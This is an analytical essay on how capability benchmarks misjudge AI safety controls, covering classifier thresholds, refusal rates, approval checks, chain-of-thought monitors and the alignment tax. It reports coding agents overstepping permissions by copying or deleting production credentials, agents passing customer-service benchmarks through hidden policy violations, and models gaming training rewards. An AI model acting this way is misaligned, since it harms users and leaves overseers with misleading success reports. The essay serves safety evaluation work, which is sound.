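# When capability benchmarks are used to judge AI safety controls

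## Safety controls, benchmarks and how the cost of a control is counted

A safety control is anything that stops, reroutes or reviews what an AI system does. Developers use controls to keep models from helping with weapons, leaking secrets or destroying data, but nearly every control also interferes with some harmless work. To see how much, they look at refusals, computing bills, the output of the people who use the system, and scores on capability benchmarks. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by how many the system completes correctly. All these measures can reflect a control's drawbacks, but few of them improve when the control prevents a harm, and some get worse.

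A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files on a developer's computer. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent a routine job: move an old database to a new layout and reuse the existing configuration. The folder also held a settings file with the login credentials for a live database, which the user had not given the agent permission to touch. The agent opened the file and copied the live connection details into its migration script, where anyone who reads the script will find them. A careful agent would have written only the name of the variable that holds them.

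Qu and colleagues checked whether the agent had produced a migration script in the run and whether the script contained a production credential. Both were true. An ordinary benchmark checks only for completion, so it records a success. Suppose a control stops the agent from opening the settings file, and the agent gives up. No credential leaks, but the benchmark records a failure because there is no script, and by its score the control has made the agent worse.

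Across 20 pairings of agent and model, Qu and colleagues collected 10,000 runs on harmless tasks, and the agent overstepped what the user had allowed in 19.51% of them. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because their method adds small nudges to the tasks and spends more of its runs on scenarios where the agent has already overstepped. An earlier paper, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a fixed set of 500 scenarios. In one of them, the user asked for a folder to be tidied, and three of the four agents deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials along with the rubbish.

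The same thing happens outside coding. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined agent runs that τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, had counted as successes, and found that between 27% and 78% of them contained a hidden violation. Many of these violations were breaches of policy or unfaithful statements and may have hurt nobody.

### Kinds of control, and what a benchmark scores

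Safety controls act at different points. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines harmful requests. A classifier is a separate model that scores how suspicious requests or responses look and blocks those that score above a chosen level. An approval check holds back an agent's action until the user or another model approves it, as in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical action that such a check should block, in which an agent uses a credential it happened to find. A monitor reads an agent's actions or written reasoning and raises an alarm if they look suspicious.

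With a fallback, the developer sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5. On the day of release, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* pointed out that users might therefore not get the published scores.

Developers usually stack several controls, and the layers can differ a great deal in strength. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, replayed a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack Anthropic's models. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and refusal training brought that down only to 14%. Adding a classifier on the input cut it to 2%, and a further classifier on the output cut it to 0.5%. (The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had already softened their questions to get past the classifiers.)

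Capability benchmarks measure competence, as they are meant to. Terminal-Bench, a standard test for agents that work from the command line, has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and data science. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task comes with an instruction, a sealed-off computing environment, a reference solution and automatic tests that check whether the agent finished it. But Qu and colleagues observe that in coding suites generally, a run that destroys production credentials can still pass in full.

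### Two kinds of error

A control makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request or action that the control blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all requests or actions that are harmful. The table below uses invented numbers, with 100 harmful requests out of 100,000, a base rate of 0.1%.

| | Control blocks it | Control lets it through |
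|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (100)** | 90 harms prevented | 10 false negatives |
| **Harmless (99,900)** | 999 false positives | 98,901 requests go ahead |

This control blocks nine in ten harmful requests and one in a hundred harmless ones. Of the 1,089 requests it blocks, only about one in twelve is harmful. When harmful requests are rare, most of the people a control blocks have done nothing wrong, and most of the complaints a developer hears will come from them.

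A control's threshold is the level of suspicion at which it acts. Lowering the threshold moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so the control prevents more harm but also blocks more harmless work. Sharma and colleagues strongly favored prevention when they tuned their prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

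For the improved version, the researchers widened the list of permitted topics, enlarged the training data and reset the thresholds. They searched for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) while keeping false positives under fixed limits. One limit allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is a reasonable way to make a control usable, but it sets the limits first and doesn't estimate how much harm a missed jailbreak would do.

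A capability benchmark made up of harmless requests covers only the bottom row of the table. Its base rate of harmful requests is zero, so whenever a control on requests intervenes, the result is a false positive. An agent can also take a harmful action in response to a harmless request, as in the database case. That action belongs in the top row, but the benchmark counts it as completed work.

### What developers count

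The most visible drawback of safety controls is lower benchmark scores. Researchers call the fall in general scores caused by safety training the "alignment tax". Controls outside the model can lower scores too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report published alongside the model, described it as somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards and comparable with safeguards on, so the safeguards roughly cancelled the improvement. That is a real loss for a company selling the model to security teams. But the tests would show the same loss even if every request the safeguards blocked in real use came from a criminal. Preventing a harm doesn't raise a benchmark score, and it lowers the score when the harmful step was the way to finish the task.

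General benchmarks can miss a safety control's drawbacks as well as its benefits. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) note that standard harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so they used harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For each of four open models, they made a copy without its refusal behaviour, gave both versions the same prompts in six languages, and had another model judge which answer was more helpful. Their "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the copy without refusal behaviour. On two of the three prompt sets, refusals explained little of the difference between languages. Much of the loss in helpfulness came from answers that were less detailed and harder to act on, which a count of refusals would miss. Because every prompt is harmless, the measure cannot include prevented harm, and Yoon and colleagues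 measure the gain in safety separately.

Refusals on real traffic are a more direct measure, and the best-documented figures are for Anthropic's classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the 2025 system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says the increase was not statistically significant. The system also cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%.

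In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the successor system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it block any queries. It would have refused 0.05% of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the original system's refusal rate. The new design accounts for only part of that drop, because when Cunningham and colleagues compared several systems, their own version of the older design refused just 0.073% of queries.

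The same comparison shows the risk of judging designs by refusals alone. Two intermediate designs refused less often than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, so a developer who looked only at refusals would have chosen the design at 0.036%. Yet attackers found serious holes in that design about 1.7 times as often per attempt as in the final system. The ratio is based on counts of five holes and one, so the difference could be due to chance, but Cunningham and colleagues could consider it because they measured holes as well as refusals.

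A refusal rate on live traffic also mixes correct refusals with mistaken ones. Cunningham and colleagues define theirs as the proportion of queries refused, whereas Anthropic's summary describes it as refusals "on harmless queries". If somebody asked for help with a nerve agent that month and the classifier flagged the request, that flag is part of the 0.05%. It counts against the classifier as much as refusing a chemistry student's harmless question.

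Added computing is easier to measure. The 2025 classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic estimates that the 2026 system adds roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Most of the saving comes from a small "probe" that reads the internal activations the model has already computed in writing its answer, which takes almost no extra computing. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. This second check counts as the same added computing whether the flagged request turns out to be harmful or harmless.

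Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and that a smaller model reasoning at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. A developer who wants readable reasoning can therefore deploy the smaller model and let it reason for longer. This uses more computing, and the result is slightly less capable than the larger model would be with the same amount of computing. OpenAI calls the extra computing and lost capability the "monitorability tax".

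The tax can't be given as a single percentage, because it varies with the model and the amount of reasoning. OpenAI measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and CodeForces (programming contests). It trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models may be noise. The tax doesn't depend on how many deceptions the monitor catches, but OpenAI plots it against a second score, for how well a monitor can predict what the model did. OpenAI has since committed to reporting monitorability results in the system cards of future reasoning models, as long as the method remains an important part of its safety strategy.

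Delay is harder to quantify. Sharma and colleagues list reasonable latency among the requirements for a usable safeguard. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a classifier call, partly to avoid slowing routine coding. OpenAI mentions that a smaller model reasoning at length may take longer to answer, but leaves delay out of its comparison. Neither Anthropic's account of auto mode nor OpenAI's study gives the delay in seconds. Like the computing bill, such a figure would not show whether a check found anything, since the user waits just as long for one that finds a leaked key as for one that finds nothing.

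Interruptions matter most with agents, which may ask permission dozens of times in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. That ratio is a fair measure of nuisance, but it gives a prompt that prevents the loss of a database the same weight as the thirtieth request to run a test. If the old prompts prevented any harm, it was when users turned down the other 3%, and the ratio does not measure that benefit.

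How much harm an agent avoids by stopping to ask is an open question. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive agents. In *SNARE*, however, Qu and colleagues recorded their highest rate, 57.2%, for OpenHands running the model GLM-5.

Finally, some developers report how a control affects people's output. Anthropic found that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). The difference is a rough estimate of the output lost when people approve actions by hand, though those who switched may have been more productive to begin with.

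Output per person is also the only measure here that could improve when a control prevents harm. A developer who loses a database spends the next few days restoring it and ships nothing. But preventing a harm improves the measure only if the harm would have slowed that same developer's work fairly soon. A credential leaked to a stranger may never affect the developer's output.

A developer who must keep such numbers within a limit can either make the control more accurate or let more through. When does such a limit lead developers to allow harm that outweighs the work saved? Has this happened in practice, and which tests would reveal it?

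## Why a rule against lower benchmark scores favours weak controls

To weigh blocked work against harm, a developer has to put both in the same unit, and money is the simplest. Let c be the average cost of a false positive, such as the time a user loses when a control blocks a harmless command, and let L be the average loss from a false negative. FPR is the false positive rate among harmless actions, and FNR is the false negative rate among harmful ones. With a base rate of b, the expected loss per action is

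(1 − b) · c · FPR + b · L · FNR

The first term is lost work and the second is harm. A capability benchmark with almost no harmful tasks measures only lost work. Suppose a model completes a share s of the tasks without the control, the control blocks easy and hard tasks equally often, and every blocked task counts as a failure. The control then lowers the score by s · FPR. If the model completes 80% of the tasks without the control and the control blocks 2% of them, the score falls by 1.6 points.

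That figure would be the same for any b and any L, and for a control that misses every harmful action. A rule that no control may lower the benchmark score by more than one point therefore sets a maximum false positive rate, which is the same for an agent that sorts holiday photos as for one that can delete a hospital's records. The maximum is lower for longer tasks. If an agent takes 50 actions per task and any block ends the task, a control that blocks 0.4% of harmless actions makes about 18% of the tasks fail.

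### The best threshold

The two costs also determine where a control's threshold should be. Take an action that has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it wastes work if it is harmless, at an expected cost of (1 − p) · c. Letting it through costs p · L on average. Blocking is at least as cheap when p · L ≥ (1 − p) · c, which rearranges to

p ≥ c / (c + L)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives a more general rule that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the simple version above. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the control should block any action that is more likely harmful than not. If a false positive costs $2 and a missed harm costs $5,000, it should block any action with at least a 0.04% chance (one in 2,501) of being harmful. If a missed harm costs $100 instead,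 the threshold rises to about 2%.

Elkan's example is a bank that decides whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. On a $100 payment, a wrong refusal therefore leaves the bank $22 worse off than approving, and a wrong approval leaves it $120 worse off than refusing. The bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%. A single threshold would be wrong for most payments, and also for most actions of an agent that can do anything from renaming a file to wiping a disk.

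The base rate does not appear in the rule because p already includes it. But many classifiers are trained on data that is half harmful, so their scores are far too high for real traffic. Elkan's formula corrects these scores if harmful and harmless cases each look the same in use as they did in training. If such a classifier gives an action a 90% chance of being harmful, but only one action in a thousand is harmful in practice, the corrected probability is about 0.9%. The control should still block the action if a missed harm costs $5,000, but allow it if a missed harm costs $100.

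All this depends on accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a threshold computed from costs guarantees little when the classifier is overconfident. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment for classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme probabilities. A developer can try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

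Developers often tune controls for overall accuracy instead, which assumes a base rate and a weighting of missed harms against false alarms that nobody chose. If only 0.1% of cases should be blocked, a control that never blocks anything is right 99.9% of the time. Elkan notes that C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, often produces this kind of classifier when one class is rare.

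The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, avoids that problem but has a similar weakness. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter that scores how harmful a prompt looks, and found the best F1 score for harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.60. Of the 970 test prompts, 720 were harmful, so this threshold suits traffic that is 74% harmful. The paper warns that the threshold with the best F1 score may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusals.

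### Three settings compared

In an invented example, an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and each blocked harmless action costs $2. The developer can choose a strict setting that blocks 8% of harmless actions and misses 5% of harmful ones, a middle setting that blocks 2% and misses 12%, or a loose setting that blocks 0.4% and misses 20%.

| Setting | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Daily loss if L = $100 | Daily loss if L = $1,000 | Daily loss if L = $5,000 |
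|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7,992 | 5 | $16,484 | $20,984 | **$40,984** |
| Middle | 1,998 | 12 | $5,196 | **$15,996** | $63,996 |
| Loose | 400 | 20 | **$2,799** | $20,799 | $100,799 |
| No control | 0 | 100 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The loose setting is the cheapest until a missed harm costs about $400. The middle setting is best from there to about $1,713, and the strict setting is best above that. Moving from middle to strict blocks 5,994 more harmless actions, at a cost of $11,988, and prevents seven more harms, so it is worth doing if each of those harms would cost more than a seventh of $11,988, or about $1,713. The best setting depends almost entirely on the product of b and L, so a harm that is ten times rarer and ten times as costly calls for the same setting.

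Suppose the developer allows a control to lower the benchmark score by at most one point. If each task consists of one action and the model would complete every task without the control, the three settings lower the score by 8, 2 and 0.4 points, so only the loose setting qualifies. That is the right choice if each harm costs $100, but at $5,000 per harm it costs $59,815 a day more than the strict setting would.

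The rule alone creates a permissive bias, which is a tendency to set controls looser than the expected harm justifies. The bias arises even if the engineers are careful and know that a missed harm costs $5,000, because the rule doesn't let them take that cost into account.

A limit can also lead to controls that are too strict. If the developer allows a ten-point fall and the engineers use the whole allowance, they will choose the strict setting even where a missed harm costs $100. The developer then loses $16,484 a day, more than it would with no control at all. Controls that are too weak are probably the more common error, since developers who watch benchmark scores want the fall to be as small as possible.

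When two controls miss the same harms, the one that blocks less harmless work is better, so the limit does no damage. It may even help by pushing engineers to build a more accurate detector. One that blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 5% of harmful ones would cost $25,799 a day at $5,000 per harm, less than any of the three settings. But building it could take months, and engineers can meet the limit in a minute by raising the threshold.

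### Harmful shortcuts that count as successes

The benchmark gives no credit for preventing harm, and in cases like the database migration it even counts prevention as a loss. Suppose that out of 100 tasks an agent passes 75 safely and five by a harmful shortcut, and that it gives up whenever a control blocks it. A perfect control, which stops every shortcut and nothing else, lowers the score by five points. The loose setting stops four of the five shortcuts and blocks 0.4% of the safe passes, which lowers the score by only 4.3 points, so the agent scores higher under it than under the perfect control.

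Elkan recommends measuring every cost and benefit from one fixed baseline, the situation before the decision. A developer who reports how far a control lowers a benchmark score measures instead from the uncontrolled agent's score, which includes any points the agent gained by breaking rules.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a gate between an agent and its tools on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The gate checks each action against rules that a program has extracted from the company's written policy. The agent passed 239 of 456 retail runs (52.4%) without the gate and 229 of 456 (50.2%) with it. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but a rule allowing a drop of at most one percentage point would still have excluded the gate.

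However, 52 of the 239 passes without the gate contained a policy violation, compared with 11 of the 229 passes with it. Clean passes rose by 31, from 187 to 218. The total still fell by ten because the benchmark also counted passes with violations as successes, and there were 41 fewer of those.

The size of this gain depends on how one reads the policy clause that requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order. In most of the 52 violations, the agent made a second change after a single "yes". Yu and colleagues argue that the wording supports asking for each change separately. But if one "yes" covers a whole announced batch of changes, the gate's gain in clean passes shrinks from 6.8 percentage points to 0.7, which could be due to chance. Many of the prevented violations may therefore have been harmless to the customer.

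In the airline tasks of the same benchmark, the gate raised the ordinary score from 39.2% to 47.6%. A forbidden cancellation or change usually leaves the booking database in the wrong final state there, so the benchmark already fails the run. When the gate blocks the action, the agent can look for a permitted way to finish. (On single attempts the improvement could be chance, but it was clearer when Yu and colleagues asked how often the agent succeeded two, three or four times running.)

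*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. Among successful airline runs, only 1 of 152 with a gate and 10 of 189 without one contained a violation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden malicious instructions, 71 of 570 successful training runs contained one. But in 26 of those 71, the action that broke the rule was the change the user had asked for, so the rule may have been at fault rather than the agent.

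The size of this bias thus depends on how carefully the benchmark checks its results, and maintainers can reduce it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classes a pass as unearned if, for example, the agent edited many files clearly outside the task. Where nobody makes such corrections, the score can lead people to choose the wrong model as well as the wrong control. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61%, but the scores fell to 16% and 27% once they discounted successes that hid a violation.

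### Few harmful cases to measure

A developer who wants to include prevented harm has to estimate the false negative rate, which is difficult when harms are rare. In the worked example, one day of traffic contains 99,900 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones. If the middle setting blocks 1,998 of the harmless actions, the developer can be fairly confident that the actual false positive rate is between 1.9% and 2.1%. If it misses 12 of the harmful ones, the actual false negative rate could be from about 7% to 20%.

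Suppose the developer runs the strict setting one day and the middle setting the next, and counts five misses and then twelve. By the usual statistical standard, the difference in misses could be due to chance, but the difference in false positives could not. A developer who acts only on statistically clear results will conclude that the strict setting has a proven cost and no proven benefit. Yet at $5,000 per harm, the unproven benefit of seven fewer misses is worth $35,000 a day, while the extra false positives cost $11,988.

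Even this assumes that the developer knows which actions were harmful. Users complain about false positives, but a miss often goes unnoticed until the damage appears, if it ever does. Published tests don't have many more cases. With the gate on, Yu and colleagues counted three violations among 116 changes to airline bookings, a rate of 2.6% with a plausible range of 0.9% to 7.3%. Anthropic's comparison of classifier designs also relied on a handful of cases.

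The average loss L is also hard to estimate from experience if it comes mostly from a few disasters. Suppose one harmful action in 10,000 costs $50 million and the rest cost nothing, so that L is $5,000. An agent with no control that took 100 harmful actions a day would cause such a disaster about once every 100 days. A developer who looked at a month without one would estimate L as zero and choose the loosest control available.

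Developers can make up for a shortage of harmful test cases by writing their own or paying people to attack the system, but the cases must be as difficult as real ones. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* compared two sets of harmful prompts and found that moving the filter's threshold changed its results less on AdvBench, a widely used set, than on the other set. Developers who tested only on AdvBench would therefore underestimate the risk of loosening the filter.

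### Choosing among many variants

Developers usually build many variants of a control and keep the one with the best results. If they judge variants by how much they lower benchmark scores, they will tend to pick the one that intervenes least. Suppose nineteen variants work as intended and lower the score, while a twentieth has a bug that keeps its filter from running. The developers would pick the twentieth because it leaves the score unchanged.

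Yoon and colleagues found a similar case in a real model when they measured how much safety training reduces helpfulness in six languages. Qwen3-32B lost little helpfulness in some languages other than English, but its safety behaviour was not activating in those languages, and its answers after safety training were less safe there than in English. A developer who ranked models only by lost helpfulness would have mistaken the small loss for careful tuning.

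Chance makes the choice even less reliable. If twenty variants all miss 12% of harmful actions and each is tested on its own sample of 100, the luckiest will appear to miss only about 6%, nearly as few as the strict setting. A developer who picks that variant will believe it protects much better than it does. Chance can also make a control appear to lose less work than it does, which would favour stricter controls, especially on a benchmark as small as Terminal-Bench, where a single task is worth more than a point. The error in measuring lost work is tiny on live traffic, which has tens of thousands of harmless actions.

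Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, connect such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Readers of the rest had no way to tell whether a higher score was due to chance.

### When a fixed limit is sound

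The standard way to design a test is to limit one kind of error in advance, then look for the method that makes the fewest errors of the other kind. A limit on false positives can work this way if it is calculated from b, c and L. For a given detector, each combination of these values has a best threshold, and each threshold has a false positive rate. A developer who has worked out that a missed harm costs $5,000 can tell the engineers to block no more than 8% of harmless actions, and they will arrive at the best of the three settings. Because the limit comes from this calculation, it needs revising whenever the stakes, the traffic or the detector change.

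In many fields, the limit isn't based on such a calculation. Clinical trials, for example, usually allow a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective and a 10% or 20% chance of missing an effective one. *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) calls these values arbitrary and objects that they ignore the relative seriousness of the two errors.

A better way to set a limit is to derive it from what is at stake. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that the US drug regulator, the FDA, should set the first limit at roughly a quarter of the ratio of a trial's cost to the company's profits from approval. If the limit is too loose, companies will find it worthwhile to submit drugs they expect to fail. With a trial costing $200 million and profits of $2 billion, the limit would be 2.5%. Using the same estimate of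 a trial's cost, *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) suggests that the FDA might consider a looser limit for less lucrative drugs. Both arguments start from the companies' incentives rather than the harm to patients.

The FDA's limit also applies to the error that exposes the public to useless drugs. A limit on lost benchmark points restricts the less dangerous error and does not limit the more dangerous one. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) is closer to the FDA's approach because it defines a filter's risk as the share of attacks it misses, and its usefulness as the share of harmless requests it lets pass. But a cap on misses can favour controls that are too strict if it isn't derived from the costs. In the worked example, a 5% cap would force the developer to use the strict setting even if each harm cost only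 $100.

A developer who inherits a limit can work backwards to find how much weight it gives to a missed harm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies the same reasoning to biopsies. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a developer who prefers the loose setting to the middle one is treating a missed harm as costing less than $400, or 200 false positives. That may be about right for a leaked password to a test server. If the harm is a deleted customer database, $400 is plainly too low, and so the limit is too low as well.

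### Controls that people switch off

A more practical objection is that a strict control protects nobody if people turn it off, ignore its warnings or bypass its approval prompts. Some users of coding agents do bypass such prompts. The expected-loss formula assumes that the control stays on and that a block is final. If either assumption fails, the false negative rate in use is higher than the rate the developer measured.

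In the worked example it takes surprisingly few such users to change the result. At $5,000 per harm, having no control costs $500,000 a day, so every 1% of traffic that escapes the strict setting adds about $4,590 to its daily loss. If 5% of traffic escapes, the strict setting has lost its advantage over the middle one, and at 13% it does no better than the loose one. (This assumes that nobody switches off the milder settings and that those who leave are no more dangerous than those who stay.)

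False alarms can wear out professional reviewers as well. *StepShield* (2026) tested detectors that watch for agents going beyond their instructions. One caught 86% of the rogue runs but flagged 78% of the harmless ones, and the study calls it "operationally useless". Only 8.9% of its alerts were correct, hardly better than picking runs at random, since 8.1% of all runs were rogue. The best detector caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only one run in a thousand were rogue, though, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct.

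People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) summarises a post by Anthropic about a review of the automated tasks it trains its models on. More than 10% of the tasks in use were suspect, either because they were broken or misconfigured or because models were gaming the reward. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about such tasks as false positives and left the tasks in training.

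A low share of correct alerts is not in itself a reason to loosen a control. The strict setting is right about one block in 85, and at $5,000 per harm it is still the best of the three as long as its blocks stay in force. The objection shows that annoyance costs more than the $2 of lost work, and that a developer should estimate the extra cost before making a control stricter. A benchmark can't help with this estimate because the control stays on throughout its tasks. Usage logs are more useful because they can show how many people turn a control off and how soon after a false alarm.

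## Safety training judged by general benchmarks

Users can switch off an approval prompt, but they can't switch off safety training, because it changes the model itself. The developer has to decide before release how much of it to apply, and often judges its drawbacks by the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define this as

alignment tax = general benchmark score before safety training − score after it

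If a model follows 64.3% of instructions correctly before safety training and 57.3% afterwards, the tax is 7 points. A negative tax means the score went up. The "before" model has often had some safety training already. Sun and colleagues started from publicly released models, so their figures measure the tax of further safety training.

Like the other measures of lost work, the tax doesn't show how much harm the training prevents.

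### How InstructGPT recovered its lost points

OpenAI encountered the alignment tax when it trained GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of internet text, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers from best to worst. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model rated highly. The contractors preferred the answers of the new model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

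But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. To recover the lost points, Ouyang and colleagues mixed the reinforcement learning with further training on GPT-3's original text. This greatly reduced the losses, and the contractors liked the answers as much as before. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT even beat GPT-3 on several of the academic tests.

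Here, attention to benchmark scores led to a better method rather than a weaker control. However, most of InstructGPT's training was meant to make it more useful. The training rarely required the model to withhold anything, which probably made the lost benchmark points easier to recover. OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions more readily may also be easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem.

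OpenAI said it cared about the tax because methods that make models worse at tasks people value are "less likely to be adopted in practice". Four years later, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) made the same point and counted difficulty of implementation as part of the tax. Neither source lists methods that developers rejected for this reason, but both describe selection that would produce a permissive bias.

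### Gradient projection

Mixing old data back in takes a lot of extra computing, and it can also dilute the safety training. Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the damage instead, with a method called orthogonal gradient projection. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's error would rise fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. A step that reduces errors on safety examples may increase errors on other tasks, so the method removes the part of the step that would do so:

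1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability worth protecting. Sun and colleagues used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and found 100 to 200 examples of each sufficient.
2. Compute the gradient for each set. A small move along one of these directions changes the model's error on that set the most, and a small move at right angles to it hardly changes the error at all.
3. Convert the gradients into directions of length one at right angles to each other, u₁ and u₂, and drop any that nearly duplicates another.
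4. Compute the safety gradient g and subtract the parts that lie along the protected directions: g̃ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂.
5. Move the weights against g̃, then repeat from step 4. Recompute the protected directions every few steps, because they shift as the model changes.

In a model with only two weights, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the method projects the gradient to (0, 4). A small step then leaves the protected ability almost unchanged, but the safety error falls by only 16 units for every 25 it would have fallen without the projection. A single small step can therefore never reduce the safety error faster with the projection than without it. Over thousands of steps the outcome may differ, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

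Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples. The table gives their results for Llama with preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make a model more likely to give the better one. The tax is the drop in the model's average score on six general tests. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and the last column gives scores on a safety test based on WildChat. Higher scores are better on both safety tests.

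| Llama 3.1 8B | Alignment tax | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 56.6 | 15.8 |
| Safety training alone | 9.0 | 97.7 | 42.8 |
| With general data mixed in | −0.7 | 57.3 | 15.4 |
| Averaged with the original weights | 0.9 | 73.2 | 30.8 |
| With gradient projection | 0.1 | 85.9 | 38.4 |

A developer who looked only at the tax would choose to mix in general data, since the general scores rose slightly. But that model did about as well on both safety tests as it had before the safety training, so mixing in general data had removed the safety gains along with the tax.

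For Qwen with the same kind of training, gradient projection had the lowest tax and the best results on both safety tests, so choosing the method with the lowest tax would have been right.

Gradient projection has drawbacks too. In four of the six combinations of model and training, it lowered both safety scores compared with unconstrained training. The largest drop was on Llama after two kinds of training in sequence, where the WildChat score was 45.8 instead of 59.4. However, it did better than plain preference training against an automated jailbreak on Qwen, cutting the attack's success rate from 54% to 24%. It lengthened one training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general data took over four hours.

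The main result for gradient projection is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on one test. Sun and colleagues average the percentage change in score over ten safety and general tests. On Llama, this average was 19.7% after unconstrained training and 33.0% with gradient projection. One of the ten is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The original model got only 1.9% of them right, compared with 0.28% after unconstrained training and 3.28% with gradient projection. Because the starting score was so low, this difference of three percentage points accounts for more than the whole improvement in the average. Sun and colleagues themselves advise readers to look at the individual tests. The gain in instruction following is more convincing. Llama scored 67.3% at the start, 43.3% after unconstrained training and 57.7% with gradient projection.

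The protection also depends on which examples are used. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness in Qwen, the model recovered little of its score on factual questions. Developers who choose the protected abilities to match their preferred benchmarks can measure only a small loss of capability while other abilities decline unnoticed.

### What general tests leave out

A fall in general benchmark scores after safety training mostly reflects forgetting, or damage to abilities unrelated to safety. Ordinary test questions seldom trigger a model's safety behaviour, so a model can show no measurable drop in these scores and still give poor answers whenever a harmless question sounds dangerous.

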